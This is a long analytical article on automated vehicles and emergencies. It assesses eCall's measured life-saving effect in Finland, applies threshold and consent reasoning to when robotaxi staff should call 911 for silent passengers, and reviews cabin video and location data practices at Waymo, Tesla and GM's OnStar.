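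The public pays for these crews. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, told Bloomberg that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. He argued that a company has less incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it.

Crews who drive to an emergency at speed also put themselves and others at risk. The Finnish rescue workers described motorists who notice the siren at the last second and brake hard or swerve, which is especially dangerous in front of a heavy fire engine. Nobody has measured how often a drive to a needless eCall ends in a crash, and Mesimäki and colleagues list it as a topic for further research. But if eCall saved about one life in Finland in five years, one fatal collision on the way to a false alarm would have cancelled out that benefit.

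### Do automatic calls save lives?

Mesimäki and colleagues say their study was the first to assess eCall's actual effect on road safety in any country. Earlier researchers had estimated what it might achieve. The Finnish result is also a calculation, because no one can identify a specific person whom eCall saved. The researchers looked for serious crashes in which the automatic call reached the emergency centre at least five minutes before anyone else's would have. They excluded manual calls because they assumed that pressing a button is not much faster than using a phone.

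The calculation for 2019 to 2023 has five steps:

1. Automatic eCalls reported an estimated 751 crashes to which the emergency services sent a unit.
2. Among 600 automatic calls that the researchers could match with rescue service records, 4.5% of the crashes caused serious injury and 1.0% caused a death. Applied to the 751 crashes, this gives about 34 with serious injuries and 7.5 with deaths.
3. Where somebody else also reported a crash with injuries, the other call came at least five minutes after the eCall in 8% of cases. This leaves 2.7 serious-injury crashes and 0.6 fatal ones.
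4. On average, 1.05 people are seriously injured in a serious-injury crash and 0.14 in a fatal one. This gives 2.9 seriously injured people who got help at least five minutes sooner.
5. Among people who died in Finnish road crashes, 36% did not die immediately. The researchers applied this share to the 2.9 people and arrived at 1.0 life saved.

The last step is the weakest because the 36% comes from people who died, whereas the 2.9 people were injured and survived. From the 36%, we can tell how often death comes slowly enough for faster help to matter, but not how many of the survivors would have died if help had come later. That could be none of the 2.9 people or nearly all of them.

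The third step probably makes the estimate too low, because it can only use crashes that somebody else reported. In the study, about 78 of the 329 matched crashes with injuries or deaths had no other call, and these may include the ones where eCall mattered most. If all 78 would otherwise have gone unreported for five minutes or more, the delayed share would rise from 8% to about 30%, and the estimate would rise to nearly four lives saved. This assumption is extreme, because people who are already speaking to the call centre through their car have little reason to phone as well. The estimate also leaves out calls through private service centres, and including them could raise it by a factor of 1.8 at most. The data are consistent with eCall saving a few lives or none.

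The number is small because only about 8% of Finnish cars had eCall in 2022 and other people usually report serious crashes quickly. Of the fatal crashes that eCall did not report and whose reporting delay the researchers could estimate, 85% were reported to the call centre within about five minutes. On a busy road, the car may call only moments before another driver does.

Faster calls also can't help everyone. In Finnish crashes with injuries in 2023, the first unit arrived nearly 13 minutes after the call on average. A person who has stopped breathing risks permanent brain damage after about ten minutes, so even an instant call will often be too late unless someone nearby can help. People with internal bleeding or rising pressure inside the skull may have longer, so a call made an hour sooner can save their lives.

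The benefit therefore lies mainly in crashes that nobody else reports. An earlier Finnish study by Sihvola and colleagues, which Mesimäki and colleagues summarise, found that long delays were most common at night, on quiet roads, in collisions with animals and in single-vehicle crashes. The RAC Foundation gives two examples from Wales in 2023. In Cardiff, three people died and two were seriously hurt in a car that nobody found for 46 hours. Near Llanfrothen, four young men died in a car that lay in a ditch for two days. We can't tell from these cases how many of the dead a prompt call would have saved, but it would have spared the two survivors in Cardiff a wait of nearly two days for help.

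A Finnish rescue worker described a similar contrast between two motorcyclists. One left the road on a bend and ended up in bushes, where searchers at first missed the rider. The other's iPhone detected the crash and sent the location, and rescuers reached him quickly enough that he survived. Two cases prove little about survival rates, but they show how an automatic alert helps when there are no witnesses.

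Mesimäki and colleagues used a different method for the years up to 2035. They examined 739 fatal car and van crashes that eCall had not reported and for which they could estimate the delay between the crash and the first call. In 44 of them (6%), the delay was at least five minutes and at least one victim did not die immediately. They then forecast how many crashes eCall would report as more cars carried it, and applied the 6% to the fatal crashes among them.

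The result is about ten lives saved between 2019 and 2035, and about 13 people with minor rather than serious injuries. The estimate of lives saved is generous in one respect, because it counts everyone who might have benefited from an earlier call as saved. The injury estimate is less well supported because the researchers had no suitable data and assumed an effect of 4%, roughly the middle of earlier estimates, which ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%.

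These numbers seem far lower than older predictions. The European Commission has estimated that eCall could reduce road deaths by 4%, and Sihvola and colleagues estimated 3.6% for Finland. But the Finnish estimate assumed that every car and van had the system, so it is consistent with a much smaller effect in a fleet where few do. EENA says eCall has been proven to save lives, but gives no count. Reed finds little real-world data to confirm the predictions, and his more cautious assessment fits the evidence better.

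### Missed emergencies

Missed emergencies are much harder to count than needless calls because call centres have no record of calls that cars failed to make. Finnish investigators examined 923 fatal crashes between 2019 and 2023, and eCall had reported eight of them. Most of the vehicles in the other 915 probably didn't have eCall. Mesimäki and colleagues do not report how many had it and failed to call, so their figures don't give a failure rate.

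A call can also reach the centre and still fail to bring help. An unconscious driver can't answer the call-taker, and where nearly all eCalls are false, as in Portugal, the call-taker has good reason to take silence as a sign that nobody is hurt. EENA warns that responding only to verified accidents undermines the main purpose of eCall, and that the eCall becomes redundant if the centre waits for a second report. Extra checks also delay the response to real crashes. So needless calls can cause missed emergencies, even if each one takes only seconds to handle.

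Calling the car back when the line drops often fails. Some mobile networks block the number ranges that eCall systems use, and calls to international numbers beginning +882 or +883 work inconsistently. EENA has worked on the problem since 2019 with only partial success.

Some missed emergencies will be more predictable, because older cars will still detect crashes after 2G and 3G networks close but will have no network on which to call for help. Sweden plans to close both networks by the end of 2027, according to *Analys av EU:s rapport om äldre eCall i fordon* (Belkow, 2026), a report for the Swedish Transport Agency. Finland has already closed its 3G networks, and its 2G licences run until the end of 2029. Britain will close 2G by 2033, and the RAC Foundation warns that up to four million cars and vans there could be left with systems that don't work.

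Mesimäki and colleagues expect the share of cars and vans in Finland with working eCall to fall from about 23% at the end of 2029 to 14% in 2030, then recover to about 27% by 2035 as people buy newer cars. All new cars in the European Union must have next-generation eCall from 1 January 2027, but this requirement doesn't cover cars already on the road.

A 2024 Swedish analysis by Andersson, which the Finnish researchers summarise, estimated that under worst-case assumptions, cars with eCall systems that no longer work would lead to between one and four additional deaths and between 10 and 32 additional serious injuries in Sweden from 2028 to 2032. Andersson assumed that working eCall prevents 2% to 5% of such deaths and injuries, a range taken from earlier predictions. If the real benefit is smaller, as the Finnish results may indicate, the closure will lead to fewer additional deaths.

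Some older cars could keep the function. Belkow describes three remedies from a technical report for the European Commission:

- Cars that also have a 4G connection to a private service centre could use it by default, but some of these services depend on a subscription and not every public call centre can handle their calls.
- Cars with suitable 4G hardware could receive a software update, over the air or at a garage, once the industry has agreed how to install and verify it.
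- Other cars would need an add-on device, which has to recognise a real crash without producing more false alarms.

These recommendations are not binding, so many owners may have to arrange a remedy themselves. Belkow expects a gap in coverage for several years.

There is no public count of the emergencies that robotaxis miss. Austin's hospital figure indicates that a few of the passengers who seemed to be asleep were ill, but it doesn't show how long they waited before anyone called 911. If cities judged robotaxi companies only by their needless calls, a company could improve its record by waiting longer before calling, which would delay help for passengers who are ill.

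## When should a vehicle call for help without the occupant's consent?

Commander Patterson objected to sending so many crews to sleeping robotaxi passengers. He told Austin's city council that most of these passengers need no further treatment, the Los Angeles Times reported. But an unlikely emergency can still justify a call if missing it would do enough harm. A robotaxi company also has to decide whether it may call at all for someone who has not asked for help and might not want it.

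### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a silent passenger is having a real emergency, C the cost of a needless call and M the cost of a missed emergency. If staff call, they make a needless call with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If they don't call, the expected cost is p × M. Calling is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

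If the probability of an emergency is 3%, roughly the share of Austin's calls that end with a trip to hospital, calling is justified only if a missed emergency is more than about 32 times (0.97 / 0.03) as bad as a needless call. If it is 100 times as bad, staff should call at any probability above about 1%.

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis and have no further test to offer. In the standard model, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). Replacing B with M and H with C gives the rule above. A 911 call is closer to treating malaria than to starting chemotherapy. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*,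 doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

In the medical model, B is the difference that treatment makes to a sick person, so M includes only the harm that a timely call would have prevented, and not the death of a passenger who could not have been saved.

This makes it easy to count the same benefit twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when the outcome that a treatment should prevent also defines the disease. A city would make a similar mistake if it took the 3% of passengers who go to hospital and set M at the full value of a life, as if all of them would have died without the call.

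Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless call costs $1,000 and preventing a death is worth $5 million. At a p of 3%, M must exceed about $32,000 to justify a call. If a call saves a life in one of every 100 real emergencies, M is $50,000 and staff should call. At one in 200, M is $25,000 and they should not, unless calling also prevents enough lasting injury to make up the difference. Austin's hospital figure does not show how often a call changes the outcome.

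The public pays for the crews, so C is close to zero in the company's accounts, and calling looks worthwhile to the company at almost any probability. A company that calls very readily may be acting from caution, self-interest or both.

The threshold also differs between passengers. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, a paper on medical testing, allows both the probability of disease and the balance of benefit and harm to vary from patient to patient. A 70-year-old who goes quiet at two in the afternoon is probably more likely to be ill than a 25-year-old who goes quiet on the way home from a bar. With one fixed rule, the vehicle will call too late for the older passenger or too readily for the younger one.

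### Why hospital transport is an imperfect measure of p

The hospital figure leaves out passengers who die at the scene, receive treatment there, or refuse to go to hospital. It can also overcount, because a crew may take a drunk passenger to hospital when there is nowhere safer.

The figure is also imprecise. If it stands for three people out of 99, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 9%. M might therefore have to be as little as about 10 times C or as much as about 165 times C.

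Austin's 3% also covers only the passengers someone called about, typically after a remote assistant had failed to wake them. The probability of an emergency is presumably lower among passengers who just haven't answered one question, so a company that applied the 3% at that earlier point would call too often.

### Calling now or checking first

Before deciding whether to call, a remote assistant can briefly check on the occupant, for instance by raising the volume, turning on the cabin lights and looking for signs of breathing. The basic rule does not include this option, only calling or doing nothing.

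Let s be the share of needless calls that the check prevents, and D the average harm that the delay does to a passenger who is really ill. Checking first saves (1 − p) × s × C and costs p × D, so staff should call at once only when

p > sC / (sC + D)

If the check might also clear someone who is ill, D has to include that harm.

Medical researchers use an equivalent threshold, the probability at which a doctor is indifferent between testing first and treating immediately. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* extends this threshold to doctors who act partly on intuition. In that model, a purely intuitive doctor sees each option as a yes or no, ignores what a test could reveal and always prefers treating to testing. An alarmed remote assistant might skip a useful check for the same reason.

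The following example keeps the two invented prices and adds four assumptions:

- Of 1,000 passengers who fail to answer a first question, 30 (3%) are ill.
- A two-minute check wakes 80% of the healthy passengers and none of the ill ones, and staff then call for everyone who is still silent.
- Three of the 30 are in cardiac arrest with a heart rhythm that an electric shock can correct, and the delay harms only them.
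- Each minute of delay lowers their chance of survival by 6% of its previous value.

The 6% comes from Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*. They studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands who were seen collapsing with ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. About half survived to leave hospital. A two-minute delay multiplies the chance of survival by 0.94², or 0.88, so a 50% chance becomes about 44%. For three patients, that is 0.17 more expected deaths.

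| Per 1,000 silent passengers | Call at once | Check for two minutes first |
|---|---|---|
| Needless calls | 970 | 194 |
| Calls for real emergencies | 30 | 30, each two minutes later |
| Additional deaths, if half of the cardiac arrest patients would survive after an immediate call | 0 | 0.17 |
| Additional deaths, if one in ten would survive | 0 | 0.03 |

The check prevents 776 needless calls, a benefit of $776,000. If half of the patients would otherwise survive, the delay costs about $870,000 in lives, so calling at once is slightly better. If only one in ten would survive, the delay costs about $175,000, so checking first is clearly better.

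The lower survival rate is more realistic for a robotaxi because the Dutch patients collapsed in front of somebody, whereas a passenger's heart may have stopped several minutes before anyone checks on them. If Ditto Kasendar's heart had stopped when his trip ended, another two minutes after nearly an hour would have made almost no difference. A company can probably save more lives by starting the check as soon as a passenger fails to get out than by shortening it.

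Other estimates of the effect of delay are similar. In Taipei, *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* found that the chance of survival fell by 7% for each minute that advanced care took to arrive. Johansen, Krumsvik and Slettvoll (2026), in *Timing is survival*, assumed the same 7% when they simulated earlier calls in Norway. Calling one minute earlier raised simulated survival in Bergen from 47.7% to 51.2%. But their formula gives 98.5% survival for a call ten minutes earlier, which is not credible for cardiac arrest. Such a rate is reasonable for a delay of a minute or two, but not for long ones.

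The example leaves out strokes, overdoses and blocked airways, which can all get worse within minutes, so including them would favour calling at once. The example also leaves out other patients in the city, who benefit when 776 fewer crews are out on needless calls, so including them would favour the check.

Staff can also call 911 and keep trying to wake the passenger while the crew is on its way. If the passenger wakes, the assistant tells the dispatcher, who can recall the crew. This avoids most of the delay, but dispatchers still have to handle every call, and a recalled crew has lost some time.

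### Consent when nobody answers

Those who favour calling first can argue that an unconscious person cannot consent, so waiting for consent means leaving them without help. Medicine has long made an exception for such cases. *The Emergency Exception*, a page from Louisiana State University Law, explains that doctors may treat without consent in an emergency because a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care merely because they could not agree to it. People often call this implied consent, although it is a judgement about what most people would want rather than something the patient has implied.

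According to FPnotebook, a reference work for family doctors, the exception to consent applies only when three conditions all hold: the patient lacks the capacity to decide, no surrogate or legal document is available, and a true emergency threatens life or limb. A remote assistant who hears nothing from the occupant can't confirm that there is an emergency. The assistant also can't be sure that the occupant lacks capacity, because someone who is asleep may be able to decide once awake.

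So the exception does not directly cover a call about a sleeping passenger, but it doesn't need to, because a call is much less intrusive than surgery. The call brings someone who can find out whether the passenger is ill and ask for consent if the passenger wakes.

The literature on paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good, supports finding out whether a person knows about the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him, perhaps because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back to learn whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

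Mill's example also supports asking first. The soft paternalist grabs the man only because talking to him has failed or is impossible. A taxi with a working loudspeaker may make it easy to talk to the passenger, so a company that called 911 before speaking would have skipped the milder step of asking.

Silence is also evidence of an emergency, but its strength depends on how the vehicle checked on the passenger. In the worked example, 30 ill passengers and 194 healthy ones are still silent after two minutes, so the probability of an emergency has risen from 3% to about 13%. M now has to be only about 6.5 times C to justify a call. If the assistant had spoken only once, quietly, through a faulty speaker, the silence would be almost no evidence of an emergency.

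A passenger may also have refused help in advance. MDedge's *Informed Consent*, a teaching case for doctors, describes an unconscious motorcyclist with a ruptured spleen. An old card in his wallet states that he is a Jehovah's Witness and must never receive blood, but somebody has crossed out that part. He may still hold that belief or may have abandoned it. A robotaxi app that let riders ask staff never to call an ambulance would create similar doubts, since the rider might have ticked the box two years earlier, or a friend might be using the account. When a refusal is doubtful, it is safer to call, because the passenger can still send the crew away, whereas failing to call could result in a death.

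More modest advance choices would cause fewer problems. A heavy sleeper could ask staff to ring a friend first, and a rider with epilepsy could explain which seizures need an ambulance. The company could then base its decision more on what that rider wants and less on what a reasonable person would want.

### What a competent adult may refuse

Those who favour asking first rely on the right of competent adults to refuse care, even when the refusal is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this doctrine replaced an older ethos of "doctor knows best" during the twentieth century. An earlier edition of the entry defines informed consent as consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. It adds that people consent to an act under a particular description, so a man who lets a doctor touch him for a cancer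 examination has not agreed to be touched for any other reason.

A rider who accepts terms of service that let a company's staff get medical help in an emergency has not clearly agreed that they may send police to a parked car because its passenger is drunk.

Passengers' right to refuse help gives staff a reason to ask whether they want it and to respect the answer. But the right is no reason to hold off calling when a passenger doesn't respond, because silence is not refusal, and an adult who wakes up can still decline treatment.

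A passenger can't decline the other effects of a call so easily, because it is too late by the time the passenger wakes. Police may arrive along with the ambulance, and in the United States the passenger may get a bill. The visit may also reveal where the passenger was, which could be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner.

In the threshold rule, C can include these harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a particular patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and doubling the weight doubles the threshold. Someone who dreads exposure could reasonably want staff to be surer before they call. But a remote assistant doesn't know which silent passengers feel this way, and has to assume an average weight unless the passenger has stated a preference.

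The needs of other patients are a separate reason to check on a passenger before calling 911, and the passenger can't waive it. Even if every passenger agreed in advance to a 911 call after ten seconds of silence, the calls would still take crews away from patients who hadn't agreed to this.

These arguments suggest that a vehicle should ask the occupant first, and wait a short, fixed time for a reply, when silence is the only sign of trouble, but should call at once when there is stronger evidence, such as a serious crash, visible bleeding or a chest that isn't moving.

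### Five passengers

The most common case, and ethically the easiest, is a healthy passenger who has fallen asleep. Staff should try hard to wake the passenger and call 911 if they fail. A taxi is better in this case because its driver can shake the passenger awake, although David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, told Bloomberg that the company's vehicles can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know how to respond, according to TTNews. Robotaxi companies already pay nearby gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open, and they could also pay trained people to knock on windows. The companies would then bear more of the cost of sleeping passengers, but staff would still have to call 911 if nobody could get there quickly.

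Staff have the strongest reason to respect a refusal of help when the person is conscious, but the assistant has to judge whether the refusal is competent. FPnotebook suggests checking that the patient understands the relevant information, reasons logically, is not being coerced and would probably make the same choice if asked again. An assistant can explain its concern, ask the passenger to repeat it back and ask again a few minutes later whether they want help. A man who calmly explains that he has had this chest pain before and is on his way to see his doctor may well be competent to refuse. The assistant should not treat a repeated "I'm fine" as a competent refusal if the man slurs his speech and can't give his destination, because a stroke or low blood sugar can impair the judgement he needs to refuse.

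His refusal also has limits. If he declines help for what he believes is indigestion and then loses consciousness, staff should call for help, because he has not refused it for a cardiac arrest. If he is driving a private car, stopping it also protects other people, so he can't object that it is merely paternalistic.

Many drunk passengers are still competent to decide to go home, and taking a robotaxi is a sensible way to get there. If the passenger answers coherently, staff have no medical reason to call emergency services. If she wakes but can't say where she is, a soft paternalist would send help, because nobody can tell what she would choose if she understood her situation.

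A drunk passenger's silence is harder to interpret. If the two-minute check woke only 40% of healthy drunk passengers, 582 of the 970 would stay silent, and the probability of an emergency would rise only from 3% to about 5%. But alcohol poisoning and choking on vomit make the starting probability higher than for someone who is merely tired. If it were 6%, silence would raise it to nearly 10%. The assistant should therefore look for breathing and vomit, not just repeat the question. Drunk passengers also have the most realistic fear of the police, so staff should tell the dispatcher when the concern is medical.

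*Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies*, a textbook, says parents normally make medical decisions for their children. An older child may be asked to assent, but outside research this doesn't override the parents' decision. In a genuine emergency, doctors may act without consent. So a 15-year-old with a sprained wrist who begs staff not to tell anyone can't make that decision alone, but staff can call a parent instead of 911. This may be the wrong step if the child seems afraid of that parent.

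For a baby in a hot parked car, D is large, so a low probability is enough to justify an immediate call. If the sensors show that the cabin is dangerously hot and the parent does not respond at once, the system should call.

A passenger threatened from outside the car is usually awake and may badly want help. Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026), a partly AI-written local news report that draws on the New York Times, describes an attack in San Francisco in January. For about six minutes, a man punched the windows of a stopped Waymo, tried to lift the car and screamed death threats at the three people inside. The software kept the car stopped while he stood close to it. Waymo staff stayed on the phone, but the company told riders that it would not remotely command a car to leave when someone is nearby. The car drove off only after the man moved away.

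The argument for asking first is weak here. Staff can be nearly certain of the danger from the cameras and the riders' words, and a long conversation would only delay the police. A rider may also be unable to speak freely if the attacker can hear. Staff should call immediately and tell the riders they have done so. The company also has a reason to act because its design removed the driver, who could have pulled away. Doug Fulop, the rider in the January attack, stopped using the service. Another rider, whom e-bikers had attacked in Los Angeles, told the New York Times that he felt reassured because the cameras were recording and there was no driver who might panic.

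### An injured stranger on the road

A robotaxi may also pass an injured cyclist who has no connection with the company. Today's vehicles probably don't have moral duties, because nobody can reason with them or sensibly blame them. If there is a duty to call, it belongs to the company and its staff.

Philosophers disagree about how much we owe to strangers, but they mostly agree that we should rescue someone when it takes little sacrifice. Peter Singer, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. His example is a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and would only muddy his clothes by wading in. T. M. Scanlon's principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is less demanding and requires rescue only when the sacrifice is slight or moderate, but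 it would still require us to phone for help.

Judith Jarvis Thomson was more reluctant to demand sacrifices. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), she discussed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had reportedly watched without helping. Thomson thought minimal decency required them to phone the police, but not to risk their lives by confronting the killer. Later research found that newspapers had exaggerated the account of the neighbours' inaction, but her argument doesn't depend on its accuracy.

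A remote assistant who sees an injured cyclist through a car's cameras is in much the same position as those neighbours. The assistant knows about the danger and can call for help with almost no effort. Working in another city is a poor excuse for doing nothing, because the company has a car beside the cyclist and can report the exact location. This is so even if nearness can matter in itself, an idea Frances Kamm defended in *Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?* (2000).

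The duty is to call for help, not to attempt a physical rescue, because an automated car that stopped beside every casualty could get in the way. The Los Angeles Times reported that in July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, told developers that some of their cars had driven through emergency scenes and obstructed ambulances. Staff don't need to call if an ambulance is already there, and a company with ten cars passing the same crash should report it only once. If the robotaxi caused the injury, the company owes the cyclist much more than a stranger would, and it has legal duties as well.

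### Does a duty to rescue require constant surveillance?

A critic could accept all this and still object to the surveillance it would involve. If companies must call for help for injured strangers, their cars seem to need software that checks every person on every pavement for signs of injury. Thousands of cars would then be watching people who never agreed to it and can't avoid it.

One reply is that a duty to rescue applies only to emergencies that someone has noticed. A doctor who sees a neighbour collapse must help, but doesn't have to patrol the street looking for people in trouble. An automated driving system already has to detect a person lying in the road to avoid running them over. If it then requests advice from a remote assistant, the company learns of a possible emergency without any extra monitoring.

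The critic can answer that detecting an obstacle is different from recognising an injury. Judging whether a person on the pavement is hurt, drunk or asleep would be a new use of the cameras. The company could limit the intrusion by analysing the images on the car's own computer and deleting them unless the software found an emergency. But the software would still examine people, and some would get an unwanted visit from the police.

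Suppose a fleet passes a million people, ten of whom are badly injured and have nobody helping them. Software that recognises 90% of the injured and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce nine correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one alert in 1,100 would be genuine, so under the threshold rule, M would have to exceed about 1,100 times C to justify an automatic call. These numbers are invented, but real emergencies would be similarly rare on most streets. Many of the false alerts would probably concern homeless people who were asleep, and repeated police visits could harm them.

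Remote assistants could review the alerts before anyone called 911, which would prevent most of the needless calls. But to find nine people who needed help, they would also look at pictures of 10,000 who didn't. Singer's principle allows for this objection because it requires rescue only when nothing of comparable moral importance is lost, and the freedom to walk through a city unwatched may well be comparable.

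A limited duty avoids most of this conflict. Companies should respond to emergencies that their driving software and staff already come across, but they don't have to build a system to search for more. They also shouldn't avoid the duty by choosing not to know about emergencies. A company can reasonably decline to build an injury detector out of respect for pedestrians, but if its cars already alert staff to a person lying in the road, it shouldn't switch the alert off so that nobody has to respond.

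## What happens to the data a vehicle collects about the people in it?

The cameras that let a remote assistant see a collapsed rider also film many riders who are well. Software handles most of these recordings without anyone looking at them, but people have already decided how it does so through code, settings, privacy policies and contracts. General Motors (GM) is the best-documented example of what such decisions can lead to. According to US regulators, GM sold drivers' locations and driving records collected through OnStar, its emergency help and navigation service.

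### From the sensor to the company's computers

A car's sensors produce far more data than a mobile connection can cheaply carry, so the car discards most of it. A common design keeps the last few seconds or minutes of data in a loop of temporary memory. New data overwrites the oldest, but an event such as an airbag going off or a sudden swerve makes the software copy the loop to permanent storage.

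Some of the data a car saves stays in the car. Most new American cars have an event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds of readings from before a crash, including speed, braking and seat-belt use. It holds no video or sound, and an investigator normally has to plug in a device to read it. For years the federal standard was five seconds of data. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator extended this to 20 seconds for future models.

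Engineers can also write triggers to find examples for training software. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described one in 2019. Tesla's software kept treating a bicycle on the back of a car as a separate road user, so engineers had customers' cars search for similar scenes and send back the images. Staff labelled the images and retrained the software. The drivers did nothing to trigger the collection and would not have noticed it.

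| Step | What software can do during a trip | What people decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Run the cameras and log the position | Which sensors to fit and when they run |
| Saving | Keep a clip when a trigger event occurs | Which events count |
| Uploading | Send the clip over the mobile network | The company's default and, in some cars, the owner's setting |
| Viewing | Put the clip in an employee's queue | Who may open it and whether the system logs each viewing |
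| Training | Add the clip to a set of examples | Whether people can opt out |
| Deleting | Erase the clip at a set age | The age, if the company has set one |

Tesla's owner's manuals have described a cabin camera whose video stays in the car by default. If the owner turns on data sharing, the car can send Tesla a short clip when a serious event such as a crash occurs. The owner's choice also covers passengers, who may not know that the setting exists.

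Limiting what a car uploads gives little protection if many employees can open the uploaded data. In April 2023 Reuters reported, based on interviews with former employees, that Tesla staff had shared recordings from customers' cars in internal chats between 2019 and 2022. Some were embarrassing, including one of a naked man approaching a car. Tesla may have tightened its controls since, but owners have no way to check.

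### What Waymo records, and why

According to Waymo's services privacy policy (2026), last updated on 25 August, interior cameras record video during trips. Interior microphones record audio only during a voice call with Rider Support or when a rider has enabled them. Outside microphones detect sirens, and Waymo has added safeguards intended to limit how much human speech they collect.

The video therefore starts without any action by the rider, and the policy offers no switch for the cabin camera comparable to Tesla's data-sharing setting. Audio requires an action, but one person can start it for everyone in the car. If a rider calls support about the route, the microphone will probably also pick up a friend talking in the next seat.

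Waymo does not state in the policy whether video of a whole trip leaves the car or only clips around certain events, and it does not name the employees who may watch. It gives broad reasons for using riders' information: providing trips and support, research, developing products, investigating collisions and fraud, enforcing its rules and answering legal demands.

Waymo may also use riders' information to personalise advertisements. Trip history is a likely source, because Waymo infers which destinations a rider visits often and lists advertising among the uses of such inferences. It is less clear whether cabin video could contribute. In the European part of its policy, Waymo lists the data it uses for personalised advertising and does not include camera recordings. The general part, which applies to American riders, has no such list. Waymo also tells Californians that it may "sell" identifiers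 and records of online activity to advertising partners or "share" them with those partners, as state law defines those words. It does not include video in that statement. Riders can opt out, although a browser's opt-out signal may work only for that browser or device.

Other people can learn about a trip more directly. If an employer pays for any part of a ride, Waymo may tell it who travelled, when, from where and to where, so an employee who uses a company code to get to a clinic could reveal the visit to their employer. A parent with a linked account can follow a teenager's trip live.

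Waymo's retention terms are flexible. It keeps names, email addresses and trip histories while the account is active. It promises to keep other personal information no longer than is reasonably necessary for the purposes in its policy, but one of those purposes, improving its products, has no end date. An auditor would therefore have to decide what is necessary before checking whether Waymo had kept its promise. The auditor could more easily check a fixed limit, such as a promise to delete ordinary cabin video after 30 days, by looking for older video.

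Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because a passenger may sue over a crash a year later and both sides will want the video. But that reason for keeping recordings doesn't apply to uneventful rides.

### The dispute over cabin video and AI training

On 5 April 2025 Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher who often finds unreleased features in apps, posted a screenshot of a privacy page that Waymo had not yet published. Under the wording quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Considering Using In-Vehicle Cameras to Sell Ads and Train Its AI*, riders could stop Waymo or its affiliates from using their personal information to train generative AI, which produces text, images or video. That information included interior camera data "associated with your identity". The page also mentioned tailoring ads to riders' interests.

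Waymo told Gizmodo that the text on the page was a placeholder and that the feature would let riders opt out of data collection for machine learning without changing its privacy policy. It added that it used the data to train models for safety, as well as for the purposes its passenger safety plan now gives for the cabin cameras. TechSpot reports that Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina said the company's machine-learning systems were not designed to identify individuals from this data and that it had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising.

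In its reply, Waymo confirmed that it trains software on data from inside its cars, but not that it trains generative AI on it. The assurance about identity and the leaked phrase can both be true. For example, a model may learn only to spot a bag on a seat, while the clip it learned from is stored under the rider's account. "No plans" describes what Waymo intended in April 2025 and doesn't bind the company.

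Waymo's August 2026 policy does not list an opt-out from model training among riders' choices, though the company may offer one in the app. An opt-out is most useful before the first trip. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit many clips at once, so deleting one clip later does not reverse its effect.

Waymo has a good safety argument for using real footage, since examples of medical emergencies are scarce. If it could use footage only from riders who volunteered, it would have even fewer examples, and perhaps too few of groups such as older people for the software to work as well for them. Finding lost phones is a smaller benefit, but one that riders want.

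However, this argument is about what the footage shows. A model can learn to recognise a seizure without the rider's name, so Waymo could separate the clip from the account before training and still get nearly all of the benefit. The argument also doesn't justify using trip histories for advertising.

### General Motors and OnStar

GM launched OnStar in 1996 to connect drivers with a representative who could pass information to first responders. The service later added navigation and other features, and some cars had a faster data connection from the 2015 model year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case over what GM did with the data it collected. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so what follows is the regulators' account.

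The FTC's *Complaint* describes two separate collections of data. The table also draws on The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* for what LexisNexis received.

| | Location records | Driving-behaviour records |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | About nine million with newer OnStar equipment | Those enrolled in a feature called Smart Driver |
| Content | Position, speed, heading and time every three seconds, with a trip number; from 2019, a link to the vehicle identification number | Name, address, mileage, hard braking, acceleration and speeds above 80 mph; for LexisNexis, also times and seat-belt use |
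| Direct buyers | Wejo, a British car data company, then Jacobs, an engineering consultancy | Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions |
| Later users | Firms working on transport planning, outdoor advertising and shop locations, among others | Insurers |

A car that records its position every three seconds produces 1,200 points an hour, or about 438,000 a year if it is driven for an hour a day. This fits the FTC's statement that GM collected hundreds of thousands of points from a single vehicle. GM's contracts called for coordinates to six decimal places, which the FTC equates with a precision of about 11 centimetres. The positions were probably less accurate than that, because ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres, but they were still good enough to follow one car as it circled a hospital's parking garage.

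The programme that collected the locations started whenever the driver turned on the ignition. GM first created it for internal purposes and ran it on about 500,000 vehicles. It later expanded the programme to nine million because a contract with a buyer required it. Each upload was automatic, but people negotiated the contract that determined which cars sent their locations.

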